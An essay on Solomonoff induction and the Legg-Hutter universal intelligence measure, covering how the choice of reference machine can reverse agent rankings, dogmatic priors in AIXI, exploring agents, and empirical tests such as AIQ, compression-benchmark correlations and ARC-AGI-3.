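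The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes this complaint in an essay in Glass Bead. He thinks it is a mistake to equate general intelligence with induction, or induction with compression. He argues that a general intelligence also needs deduction, abduction (reasoning towards an explanation) and an understanding of what its concepts mean. In his view, simplicity is useful to someone who knows the context and can judge when to apply it, but it can mislead as a general rule because a false theory may be simpler than its true rival in some contexts.

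Negarestani relies on Sterkenburg's analysis to call the formal notion of simplicity viciously circular. He adds that any argument for preferring one inductive assumption to another would need a further inductive argument, and so on without end. His charge of circularity goes somewhat beyond Sterkenburg, who concludes that the argument for Occam's razor has no force, not that the definitions are defective.

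Two of Negarestani's other arguments apply to more than induction. One is Bertrand Russell's observation that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with false memories of a past. Solomonoff's predictor relies on its record of past bits, and nothing in the theory shows that the record is accurate. But deduction and abduction can't show that either. The other comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Negarestani says that a purely inductive machine therefore cannot determine which model it inhabits, and that a combination of methods would have avoided the problem. It is hard to see how, since Gödel's theorems would apply equally to a machine that combined all three methods.

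His emphasis on concepts is more persuasive. Goodman's puzzle is about which words to use, and Solomonoff induction leaves that choice to whoever picks the reference machine. Scientists revise their vocabulary as they learn, and introducing a concept such as gravity or the gene is often the largest part of a discovery. Putnam also thought that science escapes his diagonal argument because scientists don't follow a fixed rule. Someone proposes a theory, and the others keep it until it fails. But if a program could propose the theories, science as a whole would be a computable method, and the diagonal argument would apply to it too. Whether people can invent hypotheses in a way that no program could is a much older dispute, and there is no good evidence that they can.

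No experiment could establish that the world is computable, because every finite record of observations is computable, if only by a program that contains the whole record. The case for simplicity could in principle improve, but only with an argument that starts from plain conditions on learning and picks out one reference machine, or a narrow group of them, without first assuming which patterns are likely. Such an argument seems unlikely, since Markus Müller looked for a version of algorithmic probability that does not depend on the machine and concluded in 2010 that the dependence cannot be removed completely. If two learners can make the same predictions in every possible situation, yet we are sure that one has learned more than the other, then Solomonoff induction is at best a theory of one part of learning.

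## Whether the choice of reference machine decides who counts as intelligent

In the opening example with three environments, agent A outranked agent B until we reversed the weights. Changing the reference machine can also reverse them, because program length depends on the machine. If the first environment takes 6 bits instead of 2 on another machine, and the third takes 2 instead of 6, their weights swap and B outranks A.

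| Environment | $K$ on the new machine | Weight | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0141 | 0.0078 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0563 |
| Third | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 | 0.2250 |
| Score | | | about 0.170 | about 0.289 |

With the new reference machine, agent B ranks first, although both agents behave as they did before in every environment. Data eventually correct a predictor that starts with a machine favoring grue-like hypotheses, but they don't correct the weights that such a machine gives to environments in an intelligence score.

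### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual reason for not worrying about the reference machine is the invariance theorem, which says that complexities on two universal machines differ by at most a constant. The proof is short. Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines, and let $K_U(V)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ imitate $V$. If we put that program in front of $V$'s shortest program for an object $x$, then $U$ prints $x$ too. Therefore

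$$K_U(x)\;\le\;K_V(x)+K_U(V)$$

and the same holds with the two machines exchanged. The constant $c$ is the larger of the two imitation lengths, and it is the same for every object.

A fixed number of bits hardly matters for an object whose shortest program has a billion bits, but $c$ bits can change a weight by a factor of $2^c$. In the example, no complexity changed by more than 4 bits, so the theorem allows the exchange with a constant of only 4. The weights changed by a factor of up to 16, enough to reverse the ranking.

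Every term in the score can change by a factor of up to $2^c$, so the whole score can too. A is therefore certain to stay ahead of B on the other machine only if A's score is more than $2^{2c}$ times B's. If $c$ is 100 bits, that is a factor of about $10^{60}$. Leike and Hutter call it natural to choose a prior on which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. No agent can then score more than twice as much as the random one. Even a constant of 1 bit would require a factor of more than 4, so this bound cannot guarantee that AIXI stays ahead of the random agent.

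The constant can also be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a natural-looking machine and a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program on that machine. He defines a second machine that prints the string when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the second machine ignores that bit and runs the rest as the first machine would. The second machine is still universal because it can imitate every other machine, but the string's complexity is one bit on it and about a million bits on the first.

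In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) shows how to construct, for any chosen environment, a universal machine on which that environment has a one-bit program and so a weight of 1/2. Programs for all other environments must begin with a long run of zeros. With about twenty zeros, those environments together weigh less than a millionth, so an agent's score is half its expected reward in the chosen environment, to within a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter had ranked below a very simple learner, outscores any agent that is noticeably worse at chess, whatever else that agent can do.

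AIXI is guaranteed first place only on the reference machine it uses itself, and on another machine it can lose in this way. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a finite table of everything AIXI might do in its first $n$ cycles, including its attempts to adapt. AIXI earns nothing in those cycles, while another agent that acts differently earns the full reward in each. AIXI is incomputable, but every finite table is computable, even one that nobody knows how to write down, so this environment belongs in the sum. If early rewards count for most and the reference machine gives this environment half the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI.

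### An agent too frightened to learn

Hibbard changes the machine that the score uses. Leike and Hutter also change the one that AIXI uses, and show that a bad choice can make AIXI follow any computable policy whatever, such as always pressing the left one of two buttons. They start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent presses left, $\nu$ behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts. If the agent ever presses right, $\nu$ gives it no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

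$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is as universal as $\xi$.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and measure value on a scale from 0 to 1. After rescaling, $\nu$ holds about 99% of the weight. Pressing right is then worth at most 0.0099, because it leads to hell with about 99% probability and is worth at most 1 otherwise. Pressing left is worth the expected value, under $\xi$, of always pressing left. If that is 0.1, which is low but still more than 0.0099, AIXI presses left. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy.

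Experience doesn't correct this belief while AIXI keeps pressing left. $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by the same number, and after a billion cycles $\nu$ still holds 99% of the weight. Only pressing right could refute $\nu$, and AIXI never does that unless it comes to expect almost no reward from the left button and so has little to lose.

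In this condition, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy brings still converges to the truth, so it may know how little reward the left button gives. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half of them right. In another, AIXI keeps playing the same slot machine forever because it pays something. The same can happen to any Bayesian agent that learns from reward if its prior can be reweighted freely. Leike and Hutter mention exceptions, such as an agent predicting a sequence that cares only about the next cycle, so the threat of hell doesn't deter it.

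A passive predictor can't get stuck like this. Suppose a weather forecaster is 99% sure that it never rains on Tuesdays. If it rains on a Tuesday, she sees the rain regardless of her forecast and gives up the belief. Solomonoff's predictor also sees the data regardless of what it predicts, and its error bounds rely on this. An agent's prior, however, influences which data it sees, so a bad prior can prevent the observations that would correct it.

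### No ranking holds on every machine

Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, judged on an ordinary reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also conclude that AIXI with an ordinary prior can score close to zero on a badly chosen machine, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

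Suppose a reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to a world in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999, depending only on its first action. If AIXI's first action is the one that leads to no reward, AIXI comes out as almost the least intelligent agent possible.

If agents live for $m$ cycles, some machines even give every agent the same score. Leike and Hutter use a machine whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits, one for each cycle, which determine whether to swap the agent's left and right buttons. All settings of these bits are equally likely, so either button is equally likely to register as "left" or "right", and the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

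An agent is Pareto-optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has it, so it can't provide a standard of intelligence that doesn't depend on the reference machine. Suppose agent B dominates agent A in this way. The two must act differently after some finite history, where, say, A presses left and B presses right. We can build an environment that replays this history and then rewards an agent forever if it presses left and never if it presses right. A beats B there, so B does not dominate A. The environment's program only has to contain one finite history and one action, so it exists even if A is incomputable.

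Combined with Hibbard's construction, this proof gives the stronger result that no ranking of two agents holds on every reference machine if they ever act differently in a way that affects their rewards. Each agent beats the other in some environment, and giving half the total weight to an environment where one agent wins puts that agent first. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Applying that practice to the Legg-Hutter score would leave no ranking. The proof also undermines the squeezing argument for the score, because that argument's sufficient condition for greater intelligence is that one agent dominates another, which never happens.

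In 2009 Hutter wrote that AIXI was probably "essentially" independent of its parameters, including the reference machine, though nobody had proved it. He ranked this question the least important of his 28 open problems. But in 2015 he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of reference machine, although they thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

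### Choosing a natural or small machine

Nobody would choose a reference machine with AIXI's first move or a vision of hell built into it, so results about such machines may tell us little about sensible ones. But this objection requires a criterion for what makes a machine sensible. Hutter ranked finding natural machines as the hardest of his open problems and the second most important. Genewein and colleagues call the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice", which reasonably describes the rule that shorter programs get more weight, but that rule doesn't determine which programs are short.

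One proposal is to admit only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This excludes Müller's machine with the million coin flips, because the standard machine would need all million flips to imitate it. It also excludes the button-swapping machine for any long-lived agent, since the extra program needs $m$ bits.

The test does not reliably exclude dogmatic machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that a dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, it needs a description of the standard machine, of $\varepsilon$ and of the policy, which can be as short as "always press left". The test therefore mainly excludes dogmatic machines with complicated policies. Leike and Hutter add that it only moves the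 problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine.

Hibbard's practical solution is to write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and to set minimum and maximum program lengths so that no small group of environments dominates. Numerical operations favour environments that resemble the physical world, which he accepts because our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds there. He also shows why some such preference is necessary. If we give equal weight to all finite environments of a given size that never return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, because no agent can use past events to predict later ones. Hibbard's proposal would yield a usable test, but it would measure intelligence in worlds like ours, and Legg and Hutter wanted a more universal measure.

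### Averaging over all machines

Müller tried to avoid the choice by averaging over all universal machines, with less weight for the unnatural ones. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The machine with the million coin flips can imitate the natural one after reading a single bit, but the natural one needs about a million bits to imitate it. He used this difference to define a random walk from machine to machine. Each machine reads random bits, and after each bit it behaves like some other machine, which becomes the next stop. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be the weights, and natural machines would presumably get larger ones.

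Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines in which the $i$-th leads to the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$. A walk that starts at the first machine has about a 29% chance of following the series forever, and so never returning. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine produces slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but then the choice of set is arbitrary.

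He also gives a more general reason for pessimism. If we take any universal machine and systematically exchange the objects its programs produce, we get another universal machine, and nothing in the mathematics marks either one as the original. Exchanging the first and third environments in the table above is a renaming of this kind. Müller proves that renaming makes his own method fail, and argues, without a full proof, that it would make any other method fail too. If he is right, a definition that refers only to computation cannot pick out one machine.

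### Starting from what everybody already knows

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) proposes making the dependence on the reference machine harmless instead of removing it. The paper measures program length for someone who already has a large stock of information, which it calls an information vantage point. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with internet access can obtain it with one short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". The paper drops the search for absolute simplicity and gives more weight to whatever is easy to obtain from the information we already have.

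This works well for prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. But they grant that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

They also explain why experience alone can't select the right starting point. Suppose each creature in a population is born with a fixed answer to each of 19 numbers. Every day they all face one number, and only those whose answer equals the number survive. After three days, every survivor is right about three numbers. But if all possible sets of answers were equally common in the original population, the survivors' answers to a new number are still evenly spread, so only one in 19 survives the fourth day. Selection helps only if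 some patterns of answers were already more common than others in the first generation.

Shared information helps less with agents. Two people who measure program length using the same enormous library may agree much better about which environments are simple. But a library records what has happened, while the belief in hell is about what would happen if this agent pressed the right button. Records of other agents pressing it without harm make the belief look silly to us, but they are consistent with the hypothesis that this agent will be the first to suffer, and a badly chosen machine can still give that hypothesis half the weight. The resulting score would also depend on whose library we used.

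### Letting the agent explore

One remedy is to make the agent try the right button, which AIXI never does. Several agents explore in this way and provably recover from any universal prior. One uses Thompson sampling, which *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) adapts from slot-machine problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, it would draw an environment other than $\nu$ about once in a hundred times, so it would eventually press the right button and discover that hell doesn't exist.

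Other agents explore when they expect to learn something. BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) compares both with Thompson sampling in simulated grids. All three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which sometimes moved at random instead of looking for new cells. This is weak evidence about the general case, since good exploration in a grid only means visiting new cells.

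Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a simpler method. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the reward each action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. They prove that, in the long run, its expected reward comes within any chosen margin of the best available, provided the true pattern of rewards is among its hypotheses. They cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4.

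These guarantees have the advantage of not depending on the reference machine, but they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. If it has fallen into a trap it can't escape, all its actions are equally useless, so they all count as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent must explore every trap to meet the guarantee, because any of them might contain a large reward.

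Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, formalize and prove this. They assume the world never offers close to the maximum reward forever. If an agent then explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, with probability 1 any event either eventually happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. This includes the agent's own destruction. A real-world agent that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities, so the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They propose a safer agent that, like BoMAI, leaves exploration to a mentor. This avoids reckless experiments but makes the guarantee depend on how good the mentor is.

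Exploration therefore lets AIXI-like agents recover from bad priors in worlds where mistakes are reversible. But it doesn't stop the score from depending on the reference machine, because an exploring agent still has to take a first action, and we can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a world where the agent's most likely first action is fatal. The long-run guarantees can't replace the score as a way of ranking agents either, because an agent that wastes its first billion cycles can satisfy them as fully as one that learns in a minute.

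### What would settle the question

A theorem could show that one machine is privileged. It would need a short list of conditions on reference machines that people could accept without first deciding which environments are likely. It would also have to prove that all machines meeting those conditions rank agents in the same order, at least when the agents differ substantially. Because of Müller's renaming argument, the conditions would probably have to mention something besides computation, such as physics. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so nature may have favoured some computations over others even before life began. A machine based on the operations easiest to build from matter would be less arbitrary than one a mathematician picked, though the score would then measure intelligence relative to our physics.

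A proof that every reasonable list of conditions on the reference machine admits two machines with opposite rankings would show that the choice of machine does decide who counts as intelligent. Müller's argument comes close to this for the complexity of strings, but it leaves open whether a modest restriction could stabilise the comparisons people care about, such as a person against a chess program.

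Researchers could investigate that possibility without a theorem by generating environments from short programs in a dozen programming languages, running the same agents in all of them, and seeing how often the agents' ranking changes. If it rarely changed, the extreme machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs would matter much less in practice. But people designed all those languages to make the programs they wanted easy to write, so agreement among them might only reflect what people find simple.

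## Whether the formal scores agree with ordinary judgements of intelligence

If the Legg-Hutter score captures what people mean by intelligence, a computable version of it should rank clear cases the way people do. Legg and Hutter argued theoretically that their score puts simple agents in a sensible order. Researchers have since built tests to check this, and two of these tests gave very different results in 2011.

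### Random programs as an intelligence test

Nobody can add up infinitely many environments with incomputable weights, so the test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* uses a sample. Legg and Veness generated programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

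Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th random program, $N$ is the number of programs, and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the total reward from a single trial. The formula doesn't need the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$, because random generation already favours short programs. Legg and Veness called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language whose eight symbols are instructions to move along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

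The simplest learner, Freq, tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three others were versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. The most elaborate was MC-AIXI, a small working approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose from the random agent through Freq and the three Q-learners to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. The results changed little when they varied the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, or gave the programs more time.

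In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its place at the top, while the other agents kept their order. Its model of the world was more powerful but took longer to learn, and attempts to modify MC-AIXI to score as well on short runs failed. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much time the agents get. Ordinary usage is also unclear on how much time to allow, since we call people intelligent both for learning fast and for eventually understanding deeply. Schaul and colleagues suggested dividing the agent's time into a learning phase, which isn't scored, and an evaluation phase, which the agent starts when it is ready. This would stop penalising MC-AIXI for its early mistakes, but somebody would still have to set the total time.

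*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the earlier experiment and got similar scores for Freq and the three Q-learners, but different ones for MC-AIXI, the only agent modelled on AIXI. In a survey, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test, despite several known limitations. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, a 2023 workshop paper, examined agents that use deep reinforcement learning.

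Legg and Veness's ranking gives only modest support for the score. Their agents are closely related, and several are refinements of others, so almost any broad set of learning tasks would probably put them in the same order. The experiment doesn't show that simple environments should count for more. It also used a single language, which Legg and Veness call "the first and only reference machine that we tried". They add that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct, only that the theoretical model behaves as expected when approximated.

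### Twenty people and a table of numbers

Comparing very different agents is more demanding. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test, based on ideas related to those behind AIQ, to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. The player moved around a board of three to nine cells with two computer-controlled figures called Good and Evil. Both figures followed a repeating pattern of moves and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player had to work out which was which and where Good would go next. The symbols on the screen were deliberately neutral so that people couldn't identify Evil by its appearance.

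The test used seven boards, with 350 moves in all. On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.506$), but twenty people are too few to establish that the two are equal. Calculated from these figures, the range of differences compatible with the data runs from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, which rules out a large human advantage on this test.

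Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected the conclusion that Q-learning, which learns a table of numbers, is about as intelligent as a university lecturer. They wrote that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent" and that the scores do not represent the real difference. The test therefore failed by the project's own standard. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, a master's thesis from the same project, Insa Cabrera (2011) set out to check whether the measured difference between humans and the program matched the real difference one would expect.

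The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, and used the settings that suited this kind of game. Chollet would count this tuning as knowledge the program got from its designers. The people had no practice, and much of what they knew about the world was useless on a board of coloured squares.

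The test also only loosely approximated the Legg-Hutter score. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the boards did not come from random programs on a universal machine. Legg and Veness made this objection the same year. They suspected that people did no better than Q-learning because simple random patterns suit algorithms. A defender of the score can therefore argue that the experiment did not test it.

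Insa-Cabrera and colleagues traced the problem to the universal prior itself. They argued that it gives high probability to environments with very simple patterns, and makes any rich interaction impossible even in complex ones. Legg and Veness's sample partly supports this. Almost 40% of their programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced nothing very interesting. By 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. Neither the simple environments nor the incomprehensible ones are much like the world in which we usually judge someone's intelligence, with its language, other people and accumulated knowledge. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted environments that give more weight to building on earlier knowledge, to social abilities and to reacting to others. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*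 (2012) examines the social part.

The results of other comparisons between people and Q-learning depend just as much on the task. Ruge, a psychologist in Dresden, compared Q-learning with 85 people who had to learn which of four responses went with each of four stimuli, and found that the people learned more efficiently. But on some standard decision problems, learning algorithms have outperformed people even after experimenters told the people about the context.

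Ordinary IQ tests have a similar weakness. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, point out that relatively simple programs can pass some of them. But for people in high-income countries, the tests often predict important outcomes, including academic ones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* They can do this because a person who is good at continuing number sequences is usually good at many other things too, which need not be true of a program written for that task. A test can therefore work well within one population and still be useless for comparing its members with outsiders.

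### Compression and benchmark scores

The largest body of evidence now comes from language models. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows formally that good next-word predictors are equivalent to good text compressors of a certain kind. Whether prediction or compression is associated with intelligence is a separate, empirical question.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether better compression goes with greater intelligence in 31 public language models. It measured compression in bits per character, where lower is better. It used the average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics as a stand-in for intelligence, citing Legg and Hutter's definition in support. The texts to be compressed were recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, chosen to reduce the chance that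 the models had trained on them.

The two measures lay almost on a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 (negative because fewer bits are better). Predictions from the line missed the benchmark averages by about three percentage points. This is a very good fit for models that differed in size, maker and training data.

The fit was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of web pages with scores in mathematics. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematical comparison, because the training data for these models probably included some of the benchmark questions. They tested only base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants.

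This result also differs from the theory in a more basic way. Kolmogorov complexity counts everything needed to reproduce the data, which for a compressor built from a language model includes the model itself. The largest models in the comparison have about 70 billion parameters, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The texts total about 330 million characters, or a third of a gigabyte, so by Kolmogorov's standard, storing them uncompressed would have taken far less space. Huang and colleagues reply correctly that the model's size becomes negligible if one uses it to compress enough text. But they measured how well a large trained model predicts text, and their result doesn't show that short programs have anything to do with that ability.

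The straight-line relationship has not appeared in every test. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation when they applied the original method to several newer programming models. They blamed the benchmarks' sensitivity to how a model formats its answers, and the practice of mixing instructions into a model's early training. They then gave every model the same brief extra training, on 4,995 examples, and tested it on more tasks and programming languages. This time compression correlated strongly with the logarithm of the average benchmark score, at −0.956, while a straight line had about twice the error. They think the earlier straight line was one end of this logarithmic curve. Since they chose the curve after comparing how well different ones fitted, it would be more convincing if it also predicted the scores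 of models they had not used.

Nearly equal compression doesn't guarantee nearly equal ability either. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) is about compression in another sense, shrinking a model to save computing power. Developers usually check a shrunken model by its perplexity, which is based on the same penalty for bad predictions as bits per character. Two shrinking methods could produce models whose perplexity differed by only 0.30 but whose reasoning ability differed substantially. Scoring a model alone also leaves out what it gains from tools and feedback. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that models now often work with both and can do far more with them than alone, so it proposes measuring the whole system in bits.

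In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Kolmogorov's idea. They gave language models sequences of numbers taken from audio, text or DNA, and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. GPT-4o's programs failed to reproduce the sequence 40% of the time, and those of Llama 3.1, then Meta's largest model, failed 78% of the time. Those models date from 2024, so the figures don't show what current models can do. The researchers also trained models with only 1.5 billion parameters on artificial sequences. These beat the best of the large models by more than 40% on further sequences of that kind, but did poorly on real data. Few people would call the small models more intelligent than GPT-4o, so a direct test of finding short programs can also get a clear case wrong if all its sequences come from one narrow source.

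An ordinary file-compression program is a simpler example, because it shrinks a novel without understanding a word of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) answers that such a program does pick up some of the text's structure, such as repetition, and that compression alone doesn't determine what a system understands. The essay also cites Jean Nicod's single axiom, from which one can derive all the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It is shorter than the usual lists of axioms but far more opaque, and it makes everyday reasoning harder to express. The shortest theory can therefore be a poor one to think with, unless we also count the length of the reasoning it requires.

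The correlation between compression and benchmark results may hold only within the population that researchers studied, as may be true of IQ scores. That population is language models, which learn in similar ways and tend to improve at both prediction and benchmarks with more data and larger networks. People are outside it. A good novelist would probably be worse than a fairly small language model at assigning probabilities to the next word of a web page, and nobody would consider her less intelligent for that. So although the correlation is good evidence about which language models are more capable, it is rather weak evidence that intelligence is compression.

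### Full marks on ARC-AGI-3

Similar questions have come up about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark based on Chollet's rival definition of intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills. It consists of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player has to discover what to do by acting. People can solve all of them.

At first, AI systems could solve almost none of the games. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives 0.5% as the best score of a leading model at the release in March 2026. In July the foundation reported 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it published two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the foundation used two different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game. The lower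 score came from the foundation's standard harness, and the foundation treats it as the one to compare with other models. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's definition is clearer than ordinary speech about what is being judged. In their framework, an agent is whatever turns a history of observations into an action, so Astra with the standard harness and Astra with OpenAI's harness are two agents and may well have different scores. When we ask how intelligent Astra is, we speak as if there were one answer and leave out the harness, which changed the result by 37 percentage points.

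The foundation's caution is also reasonable. A finite set of games tests only a sample of the abilities it is meant to measure, and developers can improve performance on that sample faster than on the rest. A rise from under 1% to over 60% in about six months may reflect a broad improvement in learning, skill at this type of game, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Any computable version of the Legg-Hutter score would have the same problem. Generating new environments at random would stop an agent from memorising the answers, but it could still specialise in the kinds of environment the generator tends to produce, as Yoran and colleagues' small models did.

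The full score avoids this problem because it includes every computable environment, but nobody can administer it. In practice, people use the result of a finite test in place of both the full score and their own judgement of how intelligent something is. That result can disagree with either one, and even a perfect result doesn't show that it agrees with either.

A more cynical explanation is that people change their standards whenever a machine meets them. Schaul and colleagues remark that people stopped using chess and theorem proving as indicators of intelligence, as they had arithmetic and memory, when machines became better at them than humans. The cynical explanation is partly true, but changing the standard can be fair. Chess was a fair indicator while all the players were human, because strong players could also do many other things. Chess programs could not, so people had a good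 reason to stop using chess as an indicator. Whether there is a similar reason to stop using ARC-AGI-3 depends on how well the systems that do well on it handle quite different unfamiliar tasks.

### Whose judgement is the standard?

Legg and Veness took the match between AIQ scores and their expectations as evidence for the test, while Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took a mismatch as evidence against theirs. Both groups trusted their prior judgement more than the scores. We do the opposite with temperature, trusting a thermometer over how warm the water feels.

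We trust thermometers over our skin because they predict things that our skin does not, such as when water will freeze or how much a gas will expand. We could trust an intelligence score over ordinary judgement for the same reason, if it predicted how agents will do at new tasks better than a sensible observer can. Neither of the 2011 experiments was designed to show this. Huang and colleagues came closer by finding that compression predicted benchmark averages, but they did not compare it with informed human guesses. Until some score has been shown to predict better than such guesses, a clear mismatch with ordinary judgement should count against the score.

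It is not always clear whether a score conflicts with ordinary judgement. Only a specialist has an opinion on whether one version of Q-learning is more intelligent than another, so the order that Legg and Veness found sensible reflects the judgement of AI researchers. Laypeople are sure that a person is more intelligent than a thermostat and that a dog is more intelligent than a worm. Many people would hesitate over today's AI systems, which write fluent proofs and occasionally make mistakes that a child would not. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told IEEE Spectrum that "we're building alien beings". If he is right, our judgements about these systems may be too uncertain to test a score against, and a good score might help us to form better judgements.

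A person compared with Q-learning is not such a case. If a faithful version of the Legg-Hutter score also rated them equal, its defenders could respond in two ways. They could say that people have overrated themselves, a possibility that Legg and Hutter left open. But to correct ordinary judgement, they would have to persuade us that a person is hardly more intelligent than a table of expected rewards. Or they could say that the score measures the ability to learn from nothing in an arbitrary world, which may be well worth measuring but is not what people usually mean by intelligence.

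### A test that would settle it

A better experiment would begin with agents that rival scores rank differently: a fast but shallow learner, a slow but powerful one, a narrow specialist, a language model with a fixed harness, and adults and children. Judges, including laypeople and psychologists, would watch them at tasks outside the test, without knowing which were machines, and say which agent in each pair was more intelligent. Only pairs on which nearly all the judges agreed would count as clear cases.

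The researchers would then score the agents on random programs from several reference machines and announce in advance how they expected each agent to do on new tasks chosen by someone else. For comparison, they should also predict the results from an unweighted average over the same environments and from a score like Chollet's that adjusts for experience. Another alternative is Pereyda's (2025) Artificial Intelligence Quotient, also called AIQ, which adjusts a benchmark for how complex its domains are and how similar they are to one another.

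There would be strong evidence that the score favouring simple environments captures the concept of intelligence if it agreed with the judges on nearly every clear pair, whichever reference machine it used, and also predicted performance on the new tasks better than its rivals. We would then also have some reason to defer to it in unclear cases. If an unweighted average did just as well, the preference for simplicity would add nothing. The score would fail as an account of what people mean by intelligence if the order within clear pairs changed from one reference machine to another, or if a simple table again scored as high as the adults.

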